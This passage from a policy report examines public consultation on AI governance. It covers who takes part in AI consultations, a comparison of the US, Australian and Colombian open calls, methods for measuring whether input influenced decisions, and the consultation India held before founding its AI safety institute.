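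Despite the high support, the public might have written different rules unaided. The facilitators chose the briefing material, the clauses to keep and the edits to accept, and they found the experts through personal contacts. The final group could support or reject the text but had no rival version to compare it with. Support rose after people had gone through the clauses one by one, perhaps because they understood the text better or just because they had agreed to a series of reasonable statements. Konya and colleagues acknowledged that the method suits short, readable guidelines better than technical policy and does not directly handle questions that lack consensus.

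The participants had no power to decide either. OpenAI funded the work through a grant programme, and its call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI*, said the experiments were not intended to be binding, at least for now. Even so, 79% of participants believed that their contributions would be put to appropriate use. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out its rules for the models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company then adopted some changes. The survey had a visible result, but it was still consultation because OpenAI chose what to adopt.

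A later experiment gave participants more say over the agenda. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked 40 lay Americans who should act against harms from AI in the news media, and what they should do. Participants read short stories, written by GPT-4 and set five years in the future, about harms such as misinformation, unemployment and addiction. Each person then proposed 12 pairs of an actor and an action. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped ideas that policy could not carry out, which left 228 proposals. Another 86 people rated samples of these for agreement and priority.

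The participants gave responsibility to government in 27% of the proposals, technology companies in 26%, news publishers in 21% and schools in 9%. Among the five proposals rated highest priority for each harm, news publishers were responsible for 36%, technology companies for 22%, schools for 18% and government for only 10%. Fact-checking was rated highest, while bans and strict limits on AI were usually near the bottom.

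Only one person suggested that technology companies should need users' consent before training personalised AI on them, but the second group gave the idea an average agreement score of 6.24 out of 7. A ministry that summarises a consultation by reporting the most common answers could easily miss a proposal like this.

The results are weak evidence of American opinion in general, because the sample was small and not representative, and participants agreed with most of what they saw, with an average score of 5.65 out of 7. Participants also worked alone, so nobody had to defend a proposal or hear about its drawbacks. Barnett and colleagues meant the results to inform policymakers, not replace them. They used another AI model to condense the results into one-page fact sheets, but did not test these on any policymakers. The researchers also limited the agenda by choosing the ten harms themselves,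 and replaced three of the highest-scoring ones with others that they thought policy could do more about.

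## Who is consulted, who is chosen and who is missing

Barnett and colleagues surveyed lay Americans, who gave many of the most urgent tasks to news publishers and rather few to government. A panel of publishers might have done the reverse. The result of a consultation depends heavily on who takes part, and in AI policy the participants mostly come from nine groups.

| Group | What they can contribute | What they tend to want |
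|---|---|---|
| Developers, which build AI models | Access to unreleased models, and knowledge of how they work | Freedom to release models, and tests that rivals also face |
| Deployers, such as banks and hospitals that use AI | Experience of what goes wrong in practice | Models that someone else has checked, and clear liability |
| Trade associations, which companies fund | A common position for an industry, often with legal detail | Flexible rules |
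| Academics | Research, and criticism of test methods | Funding, data and access to models |
| Think tanks | Detailed proposals, and comparisons between countries | Adoption of their proposals |
| Civil society groups, such as charities and rights groups | Evidence of harm to people whom officials rarely meet | A wide remit and enforceable protections |
| Unions | Knowledge of how AI changes work | Protection of jobs, and a say over AI at work |
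| Other governments | Test results, and experience of running an institute | Compatible tests and shared findings |
| Individuals | Personal experience, professional knowledge and values | Too varied to generalise |

The last column is only a rough guide, but participants' views often fit their interests. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, asked whether the government should restrict open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, describes some of the replies. OpenAI, which had published some of its models and kept others closed, thought there was room for both. Engine, a non-profit that promotes start-ups, stressed that open models made start-ups easier to launch. Even if both were right, officials who heard from only one of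 them would have had a partial picture.

The groups also differ in the evidence they supply. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counts the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from US agencies. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies had more than twice as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often. This is a little surprising, given the common worry that industry overwhelms officials with technical material. But citations are only one kind of evidence, and a developer that explains how its own model failed a test may be the most useful respondent an institute gets, even though it has nothing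 to cite.

### Four ways to select participants

A government can invite people, publish an open call, work with a standing group of members, or draw names at random.

Inviting people lets officials fill gaps, for example by asking a disability charity that has no policy staff and would never have seen an open call. But officials know some people much better than others. Many witnesses at the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024 came from technology companies. The witness list in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) includes the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, the president of Microsoft and the chief scientist of Nvidia. The senators also invited critics, but some of the best known, such as Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, had worked in the same industry.

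In an open call, participants select themselves instead of being chosen by officials. People answer if they hear about the call, care about the subject and have time, so those with a direct stake are overrepresented. Most of the comments that NTIA received supported open models. Aaronson compares them with a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which only 23% wanted developers to open up powerful models, 47% were against and 30% did not know. The comparison is imperfect because the poll question mentioned biological weapons and propaganda, which may have put people off, though it also gave the case in favour. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that the commenters were not a cross-section of the public.

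Membership favours organisations that can spare staff for months and, if the work is technical, have technical staff. NIST's consortium selects its participants in this way. A membership fee would exclude more organisations. Members get to know the subject and the officials far better than someone who submits a single comment, but they may come to share the officials' view of what the problem is.

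Random selection, as in a citizens' panel, can reach people with no prior interest. In 2023 Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, used foundation money to pay 40 Americans to hear from experts and discuss high-risk uses of AI. Meta and Stanford University ran an exercise on bullying and harassment with nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries. They gave the same questionnaires to a control group that did not join the discussions, which helps separate the effect of the discussions from other changes in opinion.

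Random selection has biases too. The Meta exercise drew on social media users, so it left out anyone who had given up social media because of harassment. People who accept an invitation probably also have more free time or more interest in politics than those who refuse. Small panels can also miss minorities entirely. If a minority makes up 2% of a population, a purely random panel of 40 has about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of including none of its members. Organisers can prevent this by reserving places, but then they have to decide which minorities get them.

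Some designs mix these methods. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, requires at least three groups: policymakers, the system's developers and affected parties. The affected parties volunteer in response to an open invitation and must not work for the organisations that developed the system. This stops officials from choosing members of the public who suit them. However, people can only volunteer if they know that an AI system affects them, and someone whose loan application was rejected by a model may not know that a model was involved.

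### Three open calls compared

The most detailed comparison of AI consultations is by Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, who studied one open call each from the United States, Australia and Colombia. They asked five questions:

1. When did the government consult people, and by what means?
2. What background material did it offer to help them answer?
3. How hard did it try to reach people from all parts of society?
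4. Who took part?
5. Did it show that the comments had been of any use to it?

They chose these countries partly because all three governments published the comments they received, which some other governments, such as Canada's, do not do. Governments that publish comments are probably among the more open ones, so the sample may make governments in general look better than they are.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
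|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open-weight models | Safe and responsible AI | Plan for ethical and sustainable adoption of AI |
| Open | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 326 | 510, of which 447 public | 73 |
| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 161 (36%) | 1 (1%) |
| Companies | 30 (9%) | 106 (24%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities, research bodies and think tanks | 25 (8%) | 66 (15%) | 42 (58%) |
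| Non-profits and civil society | 17 (5%) | 65 (15%) | 3 (4%) |
| Trade associations | 9 (3%) | 30 (7%) | No separate category |
| Government bodies | 0 | 5 (1%) | 8 (11%) |
| Other | 4 (1%) | 14 (3%) | 1 (1%) |

The Australian breakdown covers only the 447 public submissions. Australia received roughly one response for every 50,000 people and the United States one for every million. The Colombian column is not really comparable with the others because Colombia's form was designed for individuals and asked which sector they worked in. A professor writing in a private capacity would therefore count as academia there and as an individual in the United States. None of the three breakdowns has a separate line for labour unions.

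Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the governments had made a sustained effort to publicize its consultation. The head of NTIA announced the American call for comments in a speech at a Washington think tank, and the agency then published a notice. Colombia's science ministry used its website and social media, but its post on X appeared only five days before the deadline. Australia did the most, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables for another 204, although it did not publish who attended. The final report of an inquiry into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, came out during Australia's consultation and may have made more people want to comment on AI.

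All three governments provided some background material, but it mostly suited people who already knew the subject. NTIA's notice had 52 questions, counting sub-questions, and most respondents answered only one or two. Colombia released its draft plan two days before the call opened but did not attach it to the announcement. One respondent complained that the plan was hard to find.

The study's harshest finding, on its fifth question, was that none of the governments was truly responsive. NTIA's final report barely mentioned the comments. Colombia published its final plan six days after the call closed and wrote that citizens' feedback had improved it. However, the plan kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. When the researchers asked about this, the ministry replied that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones.

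Australia's record is better than this verdict suggests. Its interim response, published five months after the call closed, summarised the feedback, replied to particular submissions and linked public concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on AI guardrails. Aaronson and Moreno report that officials explained how feedback had influenced the creation of this group. Yet on their version of IAP2's spectrum, which adds the steps "acknowledge" and "responsive", they placed Australia at "acknowledge" with the other two countries. A finer scale would have separated Australia from those two, which hardly explained how they used feedback, although an explanation does not prove that the comments made the difference.

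California, by contrast, reported back well to the people it consulted. A state working group published a draft report on advanced AI in March 2025 and received more than 60 pieces of feedback. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), summarises the feedback and explains how the group incorporated it. But most of the feedback came from specialists. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the submissions, which left at most a quarter for everyone else.

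### Why 74% of comments is not 74% of the weight

The American figures count each comment once, however many people or how much money is behind it, so they don't show that ordinary people dominated the consultation. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), a trade association with roughly 375 member companies, sent NTIA a single comment. The breakdown gives it the same weight as a tweet or piece of artwork that an individual sent in.

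Officials may also give short comments less attention, and individuals write most of those. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments on AI and set aside the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier research suggested that short comments rarely had much substance. Individuals had written about 80% of the comments set aside. Businesses were the largest group among the 2,664 comments left after further cleaning, with 709. An official with a deadline and thousands of comments to read might well apply a similar filter, which would reduce individuals from a clear majority to a minority even if nobody had decided to ignore them.

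Agencies rarely give much weight to the number of comments alone, because campaigns can easily generate them and a simple count would favour the largest campaign. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments on US federal regulation from 2016 to 2026. About 25 million of these concerned a single decision on internet regulation in 2017, and many were template texts from organised campaigns.

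The 241 individuals who wrote to NTIA were also unrepresentative of ordinary Americans. Many of those who described themselves were engineers, computer scientists, artists or teachers with a direct stake, and very few wrote as consumers. Eighty-one stayed anonymous. Some of these gave a profession, such as artist or AI company employee, but outsiders can hardly check it. Companies also have meetings, lobbyists and invitations to testify, whereas for most individuals a comment is probably their only contact with the agency.

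The total number of comments varies by source. Aaronson found 326 after removing duplicates, NTIA reported 332, and the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gave 362. If 362 were correct and all the extra comments came from organisations, the individuals' share would fall from 74% to 67%.

### Counting participants in India's summit consultations

In 2025 MeitY, the ministry that had consulted on India's safety institute, also consulted on the AI Impact Summit, an international summit that India hosted in February 2026. It held meetings and issued an open call, and the two must be counted differently.

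The open call ran on MyGov, the government's website for public participation, and asked for input from citizens, students, researchers, start-ups, civil society and domain experts. The Hindi version of MyGov later displayed 645 submissions. Counting each submission as one participant is the simplest method, but someone may have posted twice, and at least one entry opens with news of a consultation meeting rather than a suggestion. Sorting submissions by sector is even harder, because that entry gives a name and a date but no employer, so a student and a company's lobbyist would look the same.

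For the meetings, it would be sensible to count each attendee once, under their main employer at the time, with a separate category for people whose employer is unknown. Counting organisations separately also helps, so that a company that sends five people does not look like five companies. People with two roles need their own rule. The witness list for the Senate hearings, for example, puts Mitchell under both AI ethics research and the technology industry, and the choice between them could make the hearings look more or less dominated by industry.

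A list of attendees can show which sectors were present or absent, but not who spoke, who declined an invitation or whose remarks the officials wrote down. A list from a single meeting can also mislead. According to the entry on MyGov, the third meeting, on 7 June 2025, had participants from India's start-up ecosystem. This suggests that the ministry held separate meetings for different groups. If so, counting the attendees at that meeting alone would make industry seem dominant because the meeting was intended for start-ups. Assessing the balance between sectors would require the lists from all the meetings.

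### Who is missing and why

Some groups are systematically missing from AI consultations. *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), a study of Ghana's AI strategy, cites Radu (2021), who found that governments, academics, industry and technical experts were more visible in making national AI policies than civil society, end users and marginalised communities. In education, the missing groups include teachers, parents, rural communities and speakers of minority languages, whom the policy affects most directly.

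Language is the most obvious barrier. On MyGov's Hindi site, the counter above the submissions was in Hindi, but the call for submissions was in English. A Hindi speaker with poor English could reach the page without knowing what the government was asking.

Short deadlines hurt organisations that have to ask their members before responding. A Government of India notice dated 2 June 2025 invited people to virtual meetings about the summit that same week. A company with a policy team could send someone, but a federation of unions could hardly have agreed a position by Friday. Colombia's window of just over a week had the same effect.

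Responding to a consultation takes time. Companies can make it part of someone's job, and Databricks, a data and AI company, was one of the few respondents to answer all of NTIA's questions. A nurse or a delivery driver would have to respond unpaid in their free time. People may also doubt that the effort is worthwhile. An OECD survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite found that only 32% of people in member countries thought their government was likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

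Technical framing excludes people who have relevant knowledge but don't know the vocabulary. NTIA asked about "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights", a phrase few consumers would recognise as relevant to them. It could have raised many of the same issues by asking who should be able to download and alter a powerful AI system.

Lack of publicity is the easiest of these problems to fix, and it makes the others worse because people cannot object to a deadline or a question they have never seen. Most of the speeches in which NTIA's head mentioned the call came shortly before it closed or afterwards.

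A newer risk is that officials will ask an AI model what the public thinks. At least seven US agencies already use AI tools to help analyse comments. Spangher and colleagues tested how well language models could stand in for the commenters. Only 18–30% of the feedback the models generated matched real comments. Most models agreed with government more than with any other group and with labour unions least, in some cases accepting as few as 26% of the unions' claims. Giving the models personas did not solve the problem. An agency that used such a model to anticipate objections would probably miss those of labour unions, which already take part too little.

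### Whether an umbrella body can speak for people who were not asked

Officials often deal with missing groups by inviting an umbrella body, such as a trade association, a union federation or a coalition of charities. This saves time and can bring in people who would never submit a response themselves. Whether the body represents their views depends on how it arrived at its position.

An organisation's claim to speak for its members is strongest when they choose its leaders, can leave, and have had a chance to discuss the question at hand. A union that has balloted its members on AI at work has a stronger claim than a trade association whose staff drafted a reply in three weeks, particularly if the association's members disagree. SIIA's members include both providers and users of digital content, who may want different things from AI developers. A single comment from roughly 375 companies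 is likely to contain what the most active members wanted and the others could tolerate.

Organisations that agree with a joint letter may still have more to say. The Open Source Initiative signed a joint letter to NTIA that Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology had drafted, but also sent its own letter to draw attention to its work on a definition of open-source AI. If a willing signatory with its own policy staff had more to add, a small charity that was only listed as part of a coalition probably did too.

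An umbrella body's claim to represent people mostly fails for those outside its membership. A consumer group may know a great deal about consumers from complaints and surveys, and officials should listen to it, but most consumers never appointed it and cannot remove its leaders, so it can offer evidence about them but not their consent. Some interests are also more likely than others to have an umbrella body. Aaronson cites the economist Mancur Olson's point that citizens spend their limited time on the few issues they care about most. A dozen AI companies with billions at stake will therefore organise more readily than millions of people who each face a small risk, and a government that consults only umbrella bodies will hear mainly from groups that were easy to organise.

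Officials can test a body's claim to represent people by asking how many members it consulted on the question, what the dissenters said and who paid for the work. If it consulted nobody, its reply is still worth reading as its staff's opinion, but it should not count as the view of the people it claims to represent.

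## How to tell whether a consultation changed anything

A consultation may reach every affected group and still leave the decision unchanged. A participant has influence if the outcome differs from what it would have been without that participant's input. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, similarly treats influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the input, so governments and participants often point to things that are easier to see.

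Suppose a trade union wants a new safety institute to study job losses. Officials have heard the union if they read its submission or meet its staff. They may also quote the union, but people quote views they reject as well as views they accept. For example, the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes both Google, which favoured a new copyright exception for AI training, and UK Music, which opposed one.

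The union may also get what it wanted without having influenced anything, because ministers already planned to include job losses. In 2015 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency told the Senate that 87.1% of more than a million comments supported the agency's proposed rule on protected waters. The agency then finalised the rule in line with those comments, as Balla, Beck and colleagues recount in *Lost in the Flood?*. Most commenters got what they wanted, but the agency had proposed the rule before they commented.

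A group can have influence without improving a proposal if its lobbying stops opponents from making the proposal worse. A developer might also persuade ministers in private months before an open call. Its written response then changes nothing because the draft already suits it, and anyone who studies only the consultation will conclude that the developer had no influence.

Dür compares three methods for estimating influence: tracing how a decision came about, asking people who they think had influence, and measuring how close the outcome came to what each group wanted.

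### Tracing a decision through dated documents

Researchers who use this method, called process-tracing, look for evidence of each step between a request and a decision. For a safety institute they would work roughly as follows:

1. Collect every dated version of the plan, from early speeches to the final announcement.
2. List what each participant asked for, and when.
3. Check whether the request reached the officials who were drafting the plan, for example in minutes or lists of meetings.
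4. Mark what changed between versions, and compare the changes with the requests.
5. Look for the officials' reasons in published replies, internal notes and interviews.
6. Consider what else could have caused each change, such as a budget cut or an election.

Dates are most useful for ruling out influence. If a change already appears in a draft from May, a submission sent in June did not cause it. If the change first appears in July, the submission may have caused it, but officials may also have had the same idea themselves.

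Dür's main example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group. Cowles argued that the group helped bring about the Single European Act, a treaty that relaunched European integration in the 1980s. Her evidence was that the group had access to the main decision-makers, that its ideas appeared in their decisions, and that its activity coincided with the relaunch. Each of these could be a coincidence, but together they make a reasonable case.

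The main weakness of process-tracing is missing records. If a company lobbies privately, researchers may find no evidence of it and wrongly conclude that the company had no influence. Interviews can fill some gaps, but lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence and officials have reason to deny it.

Researchers also disagree about when to call a group highly influential. An oil companies' forum vehemently opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution and successfully blocked it. A case study still described the forum as not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thought a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential, which seems right.

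### Asking participants who had influence

A survey is much quicker than process-tracing. Researchers list the participants and ask each to rate its own influence and that of the others. They can also ask outside experts the same questions and compare the answers. Participants may know about private meetings and phone calls that left no documents, so a survey can reveal influence that process-tracing misses.

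Surveys of influence measure reputations. A trade association may overstate its influence to show members that their fees are well spent, or understate it to avoid provoking opponents. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations. Experts may just repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful. Even an accurate rating does not usually show what a group changed.

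Surveys are therefore more useful for finding leads than for establishing whether a consultation changed anything. If a charity and an AI company both name the same think tank as the source of an idea, the think tank's papers are worth comparing with the drafts.

### Measuring preference attainment

Preference attainment is the degree to which a group gets what it wants. Researchers place the group's ideal, the government's starting proposal and the final outcome on one scale, then calculate how much closer the outcome is to the ideal than the proposal was:

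**gain = |ideal − starting proposal| − |ideal − outcome|**

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each distance counts, not its direction. Dür describes how Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz applied this formula to 15 European Commission legislative proposals. For each of four countries, they compared the lead ministry's first position with the final national position.

An institute's powers could be scored from 0, for a purely advisory body, to 10, for a full regulator. If the government's draft scores 6 and the final version scores 3 after a consultation, a trade association whose ideal is 2 has a gain of |2 − 6| − |2 − 3| = 4 − 1 = 3. A digital rights group whose ideal is 8 has a gain of |8 − 6| − |8 − 3| = 2 − 5 = −3, because the outcome moved away from what it wanted.

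The association's gain doesn't prove that it influenced the plan. Suppose the finance ministry had refused to pay for a regulator, and the plan would have dropped to 3 even if the association had never replied. The association's gain would still be 3, even though it had no influence. Measuring its influence would require replacing the starting proposal in the formula with the outcome without the association. The table does this for four possible histories, all with the association's ideal at 2.

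| What happened | Draft | Outcome | Outcome without the association | Gain | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The association persuaded ministers | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| The finance ministry refused to fund a regulator | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The association and the finance ministry both contributed | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| The association held off a campaign for stronger powers | 6 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

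In real cases the fourth column is unknown, and researchers have to estimate it from other evidence. Some hope that rival causes will cancel out across many decisions, which may work for hundreds of laws but not for three safety institutes.

A group's ideal is also hard to establish, because groups may ask for more than they expect to get. If the government had gone down to 1, the association's gain would have been 3 if measured from its true ideal of 2, but 5 if measured from a tactical public demand for 0.

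A single scale also obscures differences between issues. An institute has a remit, a budget, a host and powers, and a group may care about only one of them. Dür points out that a group that succeeds on 20% of issues may be very influential if those are the issues that matter most to it. Researchers can score each issue separately, but the more they divide up a decision, the harder it is to find out what everyone wanted on each part.

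Dür advises combining methods, since process-tracing probably underestimates influence and preference attainment probably overestimates it. Combining them takes more work, and there is no agreed way to reconcile conflicting results. For a single institute, though, it makes sense to calculate the gain first and then look through the documents for its cause.

### What studies of American rules have found

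US federal rules suit this kind of research because agencies usually publish the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. Business also had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments. Business sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%, according to figures from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, that appear to come from the same study.

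*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) found a similar pattern at a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews agencies' rules. In a sample of more than 1,500 rules, changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

Other research has found a smaller advantage for business. Dür cites a project that tracked 98 issues in US federal politics and found that business was only slightly more successful than other groups and that money was a weak predictor of success. The project covered all kinds of federal policy, so business may still do especially well on technical rules that get little attention from others.

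Balla and colleagues studied mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets its supporters to send identical or nearly identical comments. They collected 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules issued under President Obama, and a sample of 417 comments from companies and other organisations on the same rules. They compared each proposed rule with the final one on five points: the number of entities covered, the number of activities or substances covered, the strictness of its standards, its deadlines, and its monitoring requirements. For each comment, they calculated the share of relevant points on which the rule had changed, or stayed the same, as the comment requested.

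| | Mass campaigns | Comments from organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the EPA mentioned in its published responses | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of mentions | 3 | 14 |
| Average share of points on which the final rule matched the request | 26% | 42% |

The EPA acknowledged campaign letters and organisations' comments about equally often, but it discussed the organisations' comments far more and its rules matched them more closely. Acknowledgement was therefore a poor guide to whether commenters got what they asked for. Longer campaign letters did slightly better than short ones.

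The 16-point gap in the last row may partly reflect who sent the comments, so it does not show that campaigns are a waste of effort. Regulated companies and their allies sent 81% of the organisations' comments, while environmental groups and others who wanted strict rules ran 68% of the campaigns. Balla and colleagues could not fully separate the kind of comment from the kind of sender, and they made no claim about cause. In one of their three statistical models, the gap was no longer significant. Judge-Lord adds in *Policy Influence* that groups may decide whether to campaign based on how likely they already are to win. A group that expects to lose in private may go public as a last resort, and its campaign will then look ineffective.

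These findings apply only partly to AI safety institutes. An agency writing a rule must address significant comments because a court may review its actions. Balla and colleagues (2022) concluded that such legal demands influenced the EPA's responses to comments more than politics did, since mass campaigns usually contain little legally relevant material. A government that founds an institute by announcement faces no comparable pressure. A detailed technical submission may therefore count for less than in rulemaking, and a minister's political worries may count for more.

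The method is also hard to apply to AI safety institutes. Without a proposed and a final text, there may be no baseline for calculating a gain. Business could still have an advantage, but probably for a different reason. In rulemaking, companies can supply the legal and technical detail an agency needs to defend its decision, whereas an institute without legal powers needs access to their models.

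### Two AI consultations with a starting text

Readers can compare the California working group's draft of March 2025 with the final version, which followed in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also lists the main changes to each section.

Some changes closely match requests. Some commenters pointed out that the draft missed recent evidence of risks and the growth of safety cases, and the final version added both. Others wanted more on how whistleblower protections would work, and the group added a discussion of protecting people who are not employees.

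Respondents disagreed about compute thresholds, which impose duties on a developer once it uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Some thought the thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly. The final report strengthened its criticism of relying on training compute alone, so it moved towards the sceptics' position (a positive gain) and away from the supporters' (a negative gain).

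It is still difficult to tell who influenced which changes. The group attributed the changes jointly to further review, feedback and the rapid pace of events in AI. It named no respondents because its feedback form had promised them privacy, although some published their own submissions. About two dozen outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, had also reviewed an early draft before the first public version, so comparing the two public versions would not show any influence they had at that stage.

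The group did not explain every refusal either. Some respondents objected to comparisons between AI companies and the tobacco and fossil fuel industries because they thought AI companies were more cooperative. The group recorded this objection but wrote only that it held different views on "many" of the criticisms. Even so, its account is much more useful than a general assurance that officials considered the comments, which is roughly what Aaronson and Moreno got from Colombia. The stakes were lower than in a government decision, because the group was only advising the state and took no position on any particular bill.

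In its consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, the British government asked whether AI developers should need permission to train models on copyrighted work. It set out four options. Ministers said in advance that they preferred an exception that would let developers use work they could lawfully access unless its owner had opted out.

The government received 11,520 responses, of which 10,110 came through its online survey and 1,410 by email. DSIT's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement from the science department, gives the preferences of those who used the survey:

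| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference indicated | 1.5% |

These figures do not measure public opinion, because many respondents were creators or worked in the creative industries, and more than 3,000 responses used templates that campaigners had distributed. About 80 civil servants read the responses without AI and recorded the arguments as well as the votes. They found that some AI developers also disliked the government's preferred option, because they expected so many owners to opt out that the exception would be of little use.

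In March 2026 the UK government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out exception. It cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and abroad. It did not adopt the option that 88% had chosen, and decided not to change copyright law until confident that a reform would meet its aims.

The preference-attainment formula gives a rough measure of this result. If the options are scored 0 (training with no opt-out), 1 (the opt-out exception), 2 (the existing law) and 3 (licences in all cases), a songwriter who wanted licences in all cases gained |3 − 1| − |3 − 2| = 1. A developer that wanted training with no opt-out lost 1 (a score of −1). The equal steps between options are arbitrary, but the direction of each change is clear enough.

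The gain is provisional. In *AI and copyright*, an October 2026 letter to the responsible minister, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs a House of Commons committee, noted that the government had still not said what regulatory action it would take. It had also not yet opened a consultation, planned for the summer, on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or face).

The government's retreat has strong explanations other than the consultation. While the consultation was open, copyright became a major dispute in Parliament during debate on a data bill. The two Houses eventually agreed on a compromise that required the government to publish its 2026 report, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026). The firm adds that the government had already admitted it was a mistake to state a preference. Prominent rights holders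 were also running what the National Law Review called a "well-coordinated campaign" against the exception.

Ministers might well have retreated under this pressure without any consultation. The responses probably still mattered, because they made it hard to present the opt-out as a compromise when neither side much wanted it. The consultation also gave the campaigners a specific proposal to attack and an official figure of 88% to quote afterwards. The published record doesn't show how much of the change was due to the responses and how much to Parliament and the campaign.

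### A checklist for the country cases

If an issue was already closed, a consultation on a safety institute almost certainly did not affect it. If the government had no earlier position, nobody can show that it changed its position, although it may have formed its first view by listening. If the text changed, the consultation may have influenced it, and a specific reason for the change makes that more likely, but other possible causes still need checking.

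| Question | What to look for | California report | UK copyright consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the issue open? | Whether the government had already announced, funded or legislated for its choice | Yes, within a scope that the group had set | Yes, though ministers had a stated preference |
| Was there a prior position? | A dated draft, speech or list of options | The draft of March 2025 | The opt-out exception, December 2024 |
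| Did the text change? | Differences between the earlier position and the final one | Yes, in all five main sections | The government dropped its preference but left the law alone |
| Did the decision-maker give a reason? | An explanation that links a particular change to particular input | In part, since it credited feedback, review and events together | Yes, with the responses as one of three reasons |

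## India: consultation before the institute was founded

MeitY, India's electronics and IT ministry, held a consultation meeting about a possible AI safety institute on 7 October 2024. The government announced the institute on 30 January 2025. The ministry therefore consulted outsiders about the institute itself while the plan was still open, at least in principle.

The consultation was by invitation. MeitY does not appear to have published minutes, the written answers or a reply to them. Most of what is known about the meeting comes from press reports, two civil society groups that took part in the consultation, and an answer to a question in Parliament.

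### The questions and the invitees

Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY and chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, chaired the meeting. Odisha Bytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* relays a Hindustan Times story about it that drew on six unnamed people. The ministry had sent invitees two groups of questions beforehand, which one of them, the Digital Empowerment Foundation, reproduced in its reply:

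- **Focus and structure.** What should the institute's core objectives be? Which structure would best support its mission and let it grow? How could it develop safety tools suited to India's "unique challenges"? Who should its strategic partners be?
- **Partnerships and support.** How could the institute get key stakeholders to support AI safety? How could it build lasting partnerships in India and abroad? What role should it play in global discussions and standards?

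These questions are open enough that an invitee could have proposed almost any structure. But they presuppose that India will have an institute, and none is about what powers it should have. The second group is largely about how the institute could win support. The answers would be useful to officials, but these questions give invitees less chance to change the plan.

Press reports named these invitees:

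| Group | Invitees |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI |
| Industry associations | Nasscom, Broadband India Forum, BSA (The Software Alliance) |
| Policy consultancies and think tanks | The Quantum Hub, The Dialogue |
| Civil society groups | Digital Empowerment Foundation, Access Now |
| Universities | Several Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), which are leading public engineering universities |

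Excluding the IITs, whose number the reports do not give, eight of the 12 named organisations are companies or industry associations. All five companies are American. The list has no Indian AI developer, trade union, hospital, bank or state government, although Nasscom represents Indian technology firms.

The list is probably incomplete. Sanzgiri (2024), in *BSA Provides Guidance on India AI Safety Institute*, gives the same names but only as examples of stakeholders who received the questions, so some of them may not have attended. The ministry later told Parliament that "international bodies" had also taken part, though the press named none. Access Now, an international digital rights group, did attend, since it later thanked the ministry for including it in the roundtable.

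### What a charity asked for

The Digital Empowerment Foundation is a New Delhi non-profit that uses digital tools to help marginalised communities get information. Its submission, *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), is dated Friday 4 October, and the meeting was the following Monday, so officials had little time to study it beforehand.

The foundation wanted the institute to look at harms to consumers, such as bias, malfunctions and invasion of privacy, and at harms from making AI, such as heavy use of natural resources and unethical data collection. It suggested that the institute help develop bodies to hear people's grievances. It was more worried about AI systems making bad decisions because of limited training data than about security in the usual sense.

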